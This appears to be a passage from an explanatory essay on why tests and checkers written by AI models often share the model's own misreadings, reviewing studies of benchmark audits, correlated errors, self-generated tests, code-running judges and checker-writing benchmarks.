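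Hand-picked tests can still find faults better than random ones. Hamlet and Taylor compared random testing with partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries some from each. In their first simulations, partitioning helped surprisingly little: random tests were at least 80% as likely to find a failure. Partition testing did clearly better when it put more tests where failures were likely. The test at 3 cents is an extreme example, since a tester who suspects that a program confuses collections with sequences needs only that test. The result is strong evidence about whether the program has that fault, but it is little help in estimating the program's overall error rate.

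Tests also tend to use small totals, because those are the only ones for which a person can work out the expected count by hand. But people usually need a program for large totals, where rounding, time limits or a shortage of memory may cause problems.

Even inputs from ordinary use may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. Failures can come in clusters, so a long run without any may only mean that the car hasn't yet met the conditions that cause them. Assuming independence can make the software look more reliable than the evidence justifies, though the assumption did no harm in some of the cases Salako and Zhao analysed.

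The oracle may matter most. If it misses a share *m* of wrong outputs at random, a wrong program's chance of passing all *N* tests becomes (1 − *q*(1 − *m*))ᴺ. The sequence-counting program is wrong for 98 of the totals from 1 to 100 cents, so one random test with the right expected value would almost certainly expose it. But if the expected values come from the same misreading, *m* is 1 and the program passes every test. This is the main danger when the same model writes both the program and the tests.

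### Wrong code that passes tests written by people

Tests written by people avoid that danger, but they can still accept wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. Models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%, because the extra tests caught wrong programs that the original ones had accepted. Liu and colleagues also found defects in about a tenth of the benchmark's reference solutions. Those models are long out of date, but the problems were small and self-contained, which should have made them easy to test well.

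The gap can be much wider in a large project. In the study of eight open-source projects that supplied the jansson example, Chong and colleagues put each model-written change into its project and ran the project's own tests. Two doctoral students then independently inspected every change by hand, comparing it with the human version and tracing what it did with inputs that triggered the bug. GPT-4o wrote 75 changes for FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video. The researchers could run the tests on 56 of them, and all 56 passed. The students judged only 10 of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the changes that passed were wrong.

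Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the project's tests check other parts of the program but not the bug. Eight of GPT-4o's proposed fixes for FFmpeg changed nothing, so the program would still pass any test it had passed before.

FFmpeg was the worst case. Across the seven projects that had tests, 124 of GPT-4o's changes passed, but the inspectors judged only 60 correct, so at least 64 of the passes were false acceptances. Without FFmpeg, the gap is much smaller, with 68 passing and 50 judged correct. All three models in the study were small or fairly old and had one attempt at each change, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current models. A better model will submit fewer wrong changes, but the same tests will still accept a change that leaves the bug in place.

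SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, has a better design. Each task gives the model a real report of a fault or missing feature, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct repair, so a change that does nothing will fail. Others check that existing features still work.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how many code changes that passed the tests would be accepted by maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. It recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes), without telling them who or what had written each one. Five models wrote the changes, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

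The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged into their code years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

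That half includes changes with quite different problems. For each rejection the maintainer gave a main reason, and only some of the reasons concern correctness:

| Reason for rejection | What it implies about the tests |
|---|---|
| The change doesn't fix the reported problem, or has bugs | False acceptance, if the maintainer is right |
| The change breaks other code | False acceptance, if the maintainer is right |
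| The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | Nothing about correctness, since the tests don't measure style |

METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had functional faults. For Claude Opus 4, poor code quality was the only problem in many more of the changes. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. The Decoder, a news site, noted that many rejections came from basic functional errors, so style explains only part of the gap.

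The maintainers were fallible too. They rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, perhaps because standards had shifted or because reviewers differ on details. They also worked without the automated checks they would normally run. The models had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would, and METR says the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

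### Correct code that fails them

Tests can also reject valid work. METR had its maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid changes for only one task. That suggests false rejection is rare, but the sample was small and not random.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much larger audit, covering 138 tasks that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

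That percentage applies only to the 138 audited tasks, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because a strong model had struggled with them, and a model is more likely to struggle with a task whose tests reject correct answers. About 82 of the audited tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the other 362 may also have flaws. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated.

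Most of the flawed tests required something that was not in the task description. About 49 tasks had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human programmer had happened to choose. A correct program that used a different function name would fail at the import, before the tests checked its behavior.

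Another 26 or so had tests that checked more than the description asked for. One asked for a fix to `nthroot_mod`, a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic, which missed the root zero in some cases. The human change also fixed two other problems in the function, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Flaws like these can change the meaning of a pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned about this later change during training, so its pass was partly evidence of recall.

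OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. A few months later it audited that one too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated each one, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

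This audit found that some tests required unstated details and rejected correct programs, as in the older benchmark. Others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete program could pass. The agents' review found this second flaw in 4.1% of all tasks, while the engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4%.

Even the higher figure may be too low, because a false rejection is easier to notice than a false acceptance. Developers often investigate the error message when a good program fails, but they have no such prompt to recheck a wrong program that passes. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel out in a benchmark score, so the score may be roughly right even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong. This doesn't help someone deciding whether to accept a single answer.

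## Why a model's own tests tend to repeat its mistakes

Most questions don't come with tests that a person has written and checked, so a code-running model usually has to write its own. In a *self-generated test*, the inputs and expected outputs come from the same model that wrote the answer. These tests catch many coding slips but are much worse at catching the model's misunderstandings of the question.

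### One misreading, used twice

Suppose a model has misread the coin question as being about sequences and has written the program that prints 128. It then tests the program on 3 cents. To get the expected output, it lists 1 + 1 + 1, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, and counts 3 ways. The program also prints 3, so the test passes. The input is well chosen, because the correct output is 2 and the program gets it wrong, but a model that is counting sequences will expect 3.

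The same test would also reject a correct program, which prints 2. *CoSPlay* (2026), a study of models that generate both programs and tests, describes a real case in which a test for an array problem had the wrong expected output, so a wrong program passed and a correct one failed.

This can happen even if the model never looks back at its program, because whatever in the question suggested sequences is still there when it writes the test. In most sessions, the model can also see the program and may take the expected output from it instead of from the question. The test then only compares the program with itself. Models also seem to have particular trouble with mistakes in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models left errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to correct. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led to more corrections.

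*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how lenient self-generated tests are on 200 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed its own tests up to 40 percentage points more often than they passed the official tests. When the model supplied random inputs and an official solution supplied the outputs, the gap was at most 5 points. This suggests that most of the leniency comes from the expected outputs, though the inputs also differed between the two conditions. The models, which included DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B, are now old. Their tests did reject some of their own wrong programs, so Zhang and colleagues still consider self-testing useful.

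*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests and code together and revises both. In most of the agent's failures, the final program passed its own tests but failed the held-out tests that came with the project.

### Independence as a probability

A check is *independent* if errors in the answer don't make errors in the check more likely. Take one possible error, such as counting sequences. Let *A* be the event that the answer's author makes this error, and *M* the event that the check misses it. The check is independent, as far as this error is concerned, if

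Pr(*M* | *A*) = Pr(*M*).

When a model writes both an answer and the check for it, the check is usually more likely to miss an error the model made than the same error introduced for an unrelated reason, for example because someone planted it in the program.

The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose the writer of the answer and the writer of the check each misread 10 questions in 100, there is only one way to misread each question, and nothing else goes wrong. An answer then passes the check whenever the two readings agree. The last column of this table shows the *precision of accepted answers*, the share of answers passing the check that are correct.

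| Chance that the check repeats the author's misreading | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 questions | Precision of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 5 | 94.4% |
| 100% (one shared reading) | 10 | 90% |

The check's writer is wrong equally often in every row, and the rows differ only in how much those mistakes overlap with the author's. In the bottom row the check accepts everything, so precision is the same as with no check.

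Two people who work separately don't necessarily make independent mistakes. Suppose that half of the questions are easy and nobody misreads them, while each person separately misreads 20% of the tricky half. Each person then misreads 10% of all questions. Both misread the same question 2% of the time, twice the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent, because all their mistakes are in the tricky half.

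### Separate authors, shared faults

Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams each write the same program, running all the versions together and using the majority's output. The calculated benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

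Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

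Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. If the programs fail independently, with failure rates *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, the chance that none fails on a given input is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). Subtracting this and the chance of exactly one failure from 1 gives the chance of two or more. At the measured rates, at least two programs would have failed on about 126 of the million inputs. In fact, at least two failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

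Some of the shared faults were simple gaps in reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Copying is unlikely, since the students were told not to discuss the work and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment. They suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They tested only one problem, with programs of about 1,000 lines at most. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

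In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, but a majority vote among three still cut that to 131.

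Voting among several programs helps less when they all come from one model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 contest problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting gave less than 30% of the improvement expected from independent failures.

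Better models may not solve this. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models agree with each other more often when both are wrong. One possible reason is that they get the easy questions right but still make the same mistakes on hard ones. The problem also occurs outside code. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

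### Tests written after faulty code

When a model tests its own program, the tester and the programmer have more in common than two students do. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much this matters when the program is wrong. The study used five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) and three sets of Python tasks (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench). Each model wrote ten programs for every task. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave a wrong output, and discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. If several programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults were fairly hard to notice.

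The same model then wrote tests, either in the conversation where it had written the faulty program or in a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution. Tests written in the new conversation detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the original one. The gap appeared in all five models and ranged from 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

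Konstantinou and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the gap. It isn't due to the models writing more tests when they started afresh. In one variant, the model saw the program, wrote tests, and then questioned and revised them. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests this way, compared with 4,374 from the task alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain the gap either, because it was above 95% for every model in both the continued conversation and the new one.

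A model's tests most likely repeat its mistakes in their expected outputs. A test can run the faulty part of a program and still pass if its expected output contains the same error. This explanation fits well with the finding that tests written from the task alone detected the faulty behavior more often than the other tests did, even though in many cases they triggered it less often. However, the researchers didn't examine the expected outputs directly.

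Another experiment used new conversations that included the program. Adding the task description to the program improved detection by only 1.9 points on average, which could be chance. Removing the program and leaving only the description improved it by 13.2 points. When the models had the program, they apparently relied on it and made little use of the description. Asking them to reason step by step first didn't remove the gap. Even deliberately vague descriptions of the MBPP tasks led to better tests than a full description with the program attached.

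This can happen even when the model didn't write the faulty code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven models write tests for 318 methods with real bugs from open-source Java projects, and for the repaired versions of those methods.

| Tests the models wrote | With the buggy code in view | With the repaired code in view |
|---|---|---|
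| Confirm the bug (pass on the buggy code, fail on the repaired code) | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Expose the bug (fail on the buggy code, pass on the repaired code) | 2.98% | 8.51% |

In one example, a method that should compare only the contents of two pieces of text wrongly treated "abc" as different from the same letters stored in another form. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the two to be different. Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability that three open models assigned to each test. Tests that confirm a bug were more probable when the context contained the buggy code than when it contained the repaired code. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from repaired code also tended to write the most bug-confirming tests from buggy code.

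Every program in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment was faulty, so their figures don't show how often self-testing misleads people overall. If a model got 10 programs in 100 wrong, with faults as hard to find as these, tests written after the code would miss 8.6 of the wrong programs on average, and tests written from the task alone would miss 7.5. The experiment also can't show why tests written from the task alone missed 75% of the faults. The model may have misread the task a second time, or it may never have tried an input that reveals the fault. The researchers didn't measure how often each kind of test would reject a correct program.

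### Tests for a program that was already right

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, studied a stronger model and found a different weakness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, for documents and payments, room booking and equipment loans, and wrote tests for each. Each service had a written specification with ten requirements. The same model then acted as a verifier in a fresh context, writing tests first from the specification alone and then with the program in view. To compare the tests, the researchers used 46 *seeded faults*, small deliberate errors in a correct version of each service. They repeated the procedure five times.

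The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the seeded faults on average, and the verifier's detected 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 of the 46 faults, the builder did better on one, and they did equally well on the other 34. When GPT-5.5 took the verifier's role, it detected 85.1%, the same as the builder's own tests. But this result covers only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been a weaker tester of these services, so it doesn't show that a model from another provider can never help.

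The builder's programs passed all the researchers' hidden tests in all 15 runs, so its own tests had no mistakes to repeat. But those tests didn't cover everything the builder had got right. For example, the payment service uses a key to recognise a repeated request, so that it doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties this key to the user, not to the login session. The builder got this right every time but never tested it, so its tests would still pass if a later change tied the key to the session. Over the five runs, each set of tests had ten chances to detect either this fault or a similar one. The builder's tests detected none, and the verifier's detected six.

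The verifier had other advantages besides its fresh context. It used about 126,000 extra tokens per run, and it could add tests after seeing altered versions of the program that its first tests had missed. A verifier that worked only from the specification detected 90.6% of the altered versions. The builder might have closed some of the gap with the same extra effort.

The researchers' test software also had a bug. It ran some tests without their inputs, so those tests failed on every program, including the correct ones. This explained 282 of the 323 verifier tests that first seemed wrong. One builder worked out the cause from the error messages and left its code unchanged. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests had wrong expected results, and correcting the bug slightly increased the verifier's lead over the builder.

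Whether seeing the program helps a tester seems to depend on whether the program is correct. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models wrote much worse tests when they saw faulty programs, whose errors they could copy into the tests. In Sion and April's study, the verifier saw correct programs, which could suggest useful inputs and contained no errors to copy. When it had the program from the start, it detected 93.7% of the faults, slightly more than a verifier that had only the specification. In Zhao and colleagues' table, the share of tests that exposed bugs was nearly three times as high when the code was correct. In practice, nobody knows beforehand whether a program is correct, and the faulty programs that most need good tests are also the most likely to make those tests worse.

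The studies also measure different probabilities. The seeded faults were not selected for being ones the builder tends to make, so the share that its tests miss is closer to Pr(*M*). Konstantinou and colleagues used the tested model's own errors, which gives Pr(*M* | *A*). The difference between the two studies' figures doesn't measure dependence, because the models, the tasks and the difficulty of the faults also differ. Measuring dependence properly would require giving one model both kinds of fault on the same tasks, which neither study did.

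### Tests written from a specification

Starting a new conversation removes the faulty program, but the model may still misread the question in the same way. A written specification can prevent this if it resolves the ambiguity. For the coin question, it might include the rule "the order of the coins doesn't matter". A model that writes its test from that rule should set the expected answer for 3 cents to 2.

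Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested how much such rules help. Two Claude models wrote 48 programs for eight small tasks from short descriptions that left out some requirements, and 30 of the programs were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the programs. The number of tests for each task was the same in every row of this table:

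| What the tester had | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 of 30 |
| The description and a request to plan one test for each behavior | 2 of 30 |
| The description and a request to try invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The full specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

Doubling the number of tests written from the short description raised detection only from 0 to 3. Much of the difference came from cases that a general request doesn't prompt a model to test. For example, one function limits a number to a given range, and its specification requires an error if the lower limit is above the upper one. Six faulty programs omitted this error. Tests written from the description, with a request to try edge cases, caught the omission in two of them, while tests written from the rules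 caught it in all six.

The rules also reduced false rejections. On three other tasks, they cut the share of checks in which tests failed a correct program from 33% to zero. One task was to convert positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column letters. Three separately generated sets of tests all expected an error for 0, but the reference program returned an empty string. The task description didn't say what to do with 0, so the model had to guess, and it made the same wrong guess each time.

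The comparison favours the rules in one respect, because they contained information that the description left out. A program could be faulty because it broke a rule its author had never seen, and a tester who has the rule will find that fault more easily. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the hidden tests used to judge correctness covered more than the rules, and that on four further tasks the rule-based tests caught only 9 of 12 faulty programs. They make no claim about harder algorithms, because the models wrote 45 programs for eight such tasks without an error, which left no faults for the tests to catch.

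The tests depend on the quality of the rules. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty programs instead of all 30. When they added a wrong rule, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests had wrong expected results. A tester can also misread a good specification. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark for tests written from specifications, therefore separates failures caused by a misread sentence from those caused by a gap or contradiction in the specification.

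Often no specification exists, so the model has to write one. Zhao and colleagues had models describe what each buggy Java method was meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. The share of tests that confirmed the buggy behavior as correct fell from 3.84% to 2.69%, and the share that exposed the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.50%. Giving the models both the description and the code made little difference. The improvement was modest, partly because a description written from faulty code can include the fault.

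Haeri and Ghelichi found a similar limit when a model derived the rules from the short description. The derived rules gave only part of the benefit, because the model restated the description and missed the cases the description left out. A model that has misread the coin question could write a clear rule that each order counts separately, and every test based on that rule would expect the answer 3 for 3 cents.

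## How well models with code tools check answers

A model can check answers that it didn't write, so researchers can measure checking separately from solving. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models check programs without running them. It used wrong programs that were plausible enough to pass a weak check. One was meant to check whether any two words in a list have the same length, but it compared each word with itself. Given equal numbers of such programs and correct ones, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and they tended to call the wrong programs correct. GPT-4 judged about 80% correctly. Models were not noticeably better at checking programs for problems they could easily solve. They were also no worse at judging their own wrong programs than other models' wrong programs, which suggests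 that the same mistakes fool many models.

### Judges that can run code

People call a model that grades answers a *judge*. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that only reads an answer can't observe what happens when a program runs or look up facts it lacks. Code execution and search were the most common tools among the 34 tool-using judges whose tools the survey catalogued. When it compared five judges of this newer kind on shared benchmarks, the gains were uneven.

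Running code helps with simple tasks such as counting. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the character O. The judge had to choose between two responses, A and B. Qwen3-8B, reasoning only in text, counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B, but wrote that B had more and chose B. A judge with Python counted 58 and 60, found that B contained lower-case characters, and chose A.

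But giving a model Python doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. This table shows how often two models picked the better of two answers, with and without Python:

| Questions | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-8B, with Python | Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Instructions a program can check | 58.4% | 60.8% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
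| Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Programming | 60.8% | 54.9% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

Python helped both models with mathematics and with instructions such as the one about the letter O. It didn't help either of them judge programs, even though an interpreter can run them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small Qwen models' weak coding. After they trained a Qwen3-8B judge to use Python, it was right 94.0% of the time on the mathematics and 69.3% on the programming.

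Some of that improvement could have come from the training alone, so Xu and colleagues also trained judges on the same data without code execution. The judges with Python did better on reasoning and on following instructions, while the text-only judges did slightly better on conversation and safety. Python was also little help with facts, since a calculation can seldom show that a name or a date is wrong. On another benchmark, the trained 8B judge scored 84.1% on mathematics, compared with 74.9% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4, but only 64.8% on factual answers, compared with 82.7% for Opus.

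*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger benefit on hard programming problems. Judges chose between a correct solution to a contest problem and a wrong one written by GPT-4. A text-only judge with a detailed prompt chose correctly 38% of the time, worse than guessing, possibly because models prefer text like their own. With code execution, accuracy rose to 72%. On easy programming problems, the GPT-4-style judges were already right more than 97% of the time, and the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code added noise where there was little left to improve.

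Results on mathematics were mixed. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, the judges with code were right only about 56% of the time, and a text-only judge prompted to write its own solution first did better. On a different set of mathematics problems, the judge with code beat that text-only judge. For long factual answers, the judges used web search instead of code. Search raised one judge's accuracy from 63% to 81%, but a better prompt reached 78% without search, and adding search to that prompt gave only two more points. Comparing a judge with tools to a poorly prompted judge without them can therefore make the tools look more useful than they are.

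Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, separated the effect of Python from the effect of a more careful procedure. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to check solutions to mathematics problems step by step, once from the problem to the answer and once backwards from the answer. For each problem, the checker picked one of 128 solutions written by another model. This table shows how often the chosen solution was correct:

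| Checker | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| The step-by-step checker, without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| The step-by-step checker, with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Most of the improvement came without Python. When the checker chose from only 64 solutions, Python added 0.2 points on MATH500 and 0.5 on Gaokao2023, so its contribution is small and not very steady. The full procedure took nearly three times as long as a single reading by the original model.

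Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often the checker's code ran normally. It did in 88.2% of runs for correct verdicts and 87.3% of runs for incorrect ones, so a successful run barely indicated whether the verdict was right. The checker used Python slightly more often when its verdict was correct, and it ran no code in at least half of the cases with an incorrect verdict.

A judge may also read the output of an earlier run without running anything new. *FinExam-10K* (2026) tested this on 369 hard finance questions for which a model had written and run a program. The same model then reviewed the program, the number it had produced and the chosen answer, checking the sign, the units, the size and whether the answer matched the number. Of the 47 answers it changed, 11 went from wrong to right, 10 from right to wrong and 26 from one wrong answer to another, a net gain of one correct answer.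 These checks would catch a misplaced minus sign but not a misunderstanding of the question, which the model would repeat during the review.

Even a judge that finds the right evidence can end up with the wrong verdict. In a case from *AJ-Bench* (2026), an agent had to find a mathematics paper and rename it `answer.html`. The judge found that the file didn't exist and wrote that the agent had failed to create it. The recorded verdict was still a pass, perhaps because the judge ran out of tokens or the software read an earlier part of the judge's output. In another case, the judge accepted a change unrelated to the bug as a fix, because it lacked the knowledge of the program needed to recognise the real fault.

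### Writing a checker for answers nobody has seen yet

These judges can adapt their checks to the particular answer they are given. If a collection receives many answers to one question, a program that can check all of them, including future ones, might be more useful. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write such programs.

In each of the benchmark's 222 tasks, a model receives the same instructions and environment as a solver would, but instead of solving the task, it writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution. This can be difficult because the program must accept every valid solution, whereas a solver needs to find only one. The model therefore has to work out which features of a solution the task requires and which are optional.

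In 95 of the tasks, the solution is a set of function calls. In another 80, an agent works in a simulated environment, such as a bank's customer service system, and the checker examines the agent's actions or the final state of the records. The remaining 47 require a repair to real software. The model may test its checker on solutions it makes up, but it never sees the 4,993 cases that determine its score. Of these, 1,566 are valid, including many that reach the goal in an unusual way. The other 3,427 are invalid, and 798 of those are deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

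Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in the same software. The table includes the highest and lowest rate in each column:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

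Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. But a program that always returns FAIL would reject every invalid solution. The benchmark's main score therefore adds the percentage of invalid solutions rejected to the percentage of valid solutions accepted, then subtracts 100. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at about 62.

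Many of the checkers rejected everything. In the nine models for which Yin and colleagues had detailed records, such checkers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote checkers for all the tasks under four settings, and each time between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers rejected every case. The typical false rejection therefore came from a checker that didn't work at all for its task, rather than from a good checker that failed on an odd solution.

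At GPT-6 Astra's average rates, a PASS multiplies the odds that a solution is valid by about 12 (67.4 divided by 5.4). A FAIL cuts them to about a third (32.6 divided by 94.6), which is much weaker evidence. If the checker rejects every solution to a particular task, a FAIL doesn't change the odds. Someone who has only the checker can test for this by giving it a solution known to be valid.

The models did best on function calls, where they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average. They accepted 40.2% of valid software repairs and 27.7% of valid solutions in the simulated environments, which often allow many ways to reach the same result.

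### Assumptions that the checker's own tests share

Yin and colleagues read the code of some failed checkers, nearly all written by GPT-6 Astra, to find out why they rejected valid solutions. They found that 16 checkers did so because of a condition that the task didn't impose.

In one banking task, an agent had to submit a customer's credit card application and record why an account was closing. The checker permitted only listed operations, to catch unrelated changes to the customer's records. The list left out a query that only looks up past disputes. The task allowed this query and all nine valid test cases used it, so the checker rejected all nine. In a shopping task, the checker used a list of keywords to identify three office items. The list didn't include headphones, so the checker found only two items and rejected every valid case.

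The models had tested these checkers without exposing the problem. For eight of the 16, the model's tests included a valid solution, which passed only because it happened to meet the unnecessary condition. Two checkers for Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected any repair that changed a certain folder, although some valid repairs had to change it. The model had tested them only on repairs to other folders, and more tests of that sort would also have passed. Tests with invalid solutions wouldn't have helped either, because a checker can reject a bad repair for the wrong reason.

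The other eight checkers had never accepted a complete valid solution during testing. In the banking task, the model's test of a valid solution failed because it had used up its allowance of runs. The model submitted the checker anyway, with a final message noting that testing was unfinished.

When a model writes tests that repeat its own misreading of a task, the tests usually pass wrong programs. Here the same overlap between a test and what it tests caused valid answers to be rejected instead. Which error occurs depends on whether the mistaken assumption makes the check looser or stricter than the task.

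Running the task itself sometimes prevented the problem. In a task about exchanging a purchase, Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, carried out the exchange to see what the records should look like afterwards. Its checker accepted all nine valid solutions and rejected all eight invalid ones. In the software used for the main comparison, the same model relied on an expected exchange it never managed to run, and its checker rejected everything. Claude Code raised the model's overall score from 54.0 to 66.2, the best of any combination that Yin and colleagues tried. But OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, lowered the scores of all four GPT models they tried in it.

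Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high did little to improve its score, which rose by 0.5 in one program and fell by 1.3 in another. The model also used far more of its 20 permitted runs per task. Of the 127 tasks that involved an environment or a software repair, the number in which it used all 20 rose from 4 to 77 in one program and from 21 to 98 in the other. As a result, it often had no runs left to test the finished checker.

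Each model wrote one checker per task, so the exact ranking could change if the models tried again. Yin and colleagues chose the 16 checkers because they had failed in ways worth explaining, so the even split between the two kinds of inadequate testing doesn't show how common each kind is.

### Faults in the benchmarks' own checkers

The tasks and their checkers came from existing benchmarks. Yin and colleagues audited the checkers before relying on them. They ran each checker on every test case and investigated any verdict that differed from their own label. They then ran it again to see whether the verdict changed. They also removed or altered one condition in the checker at a time, and required each change to alter the verdict on at least one test case.

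The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because of confirmed faults:

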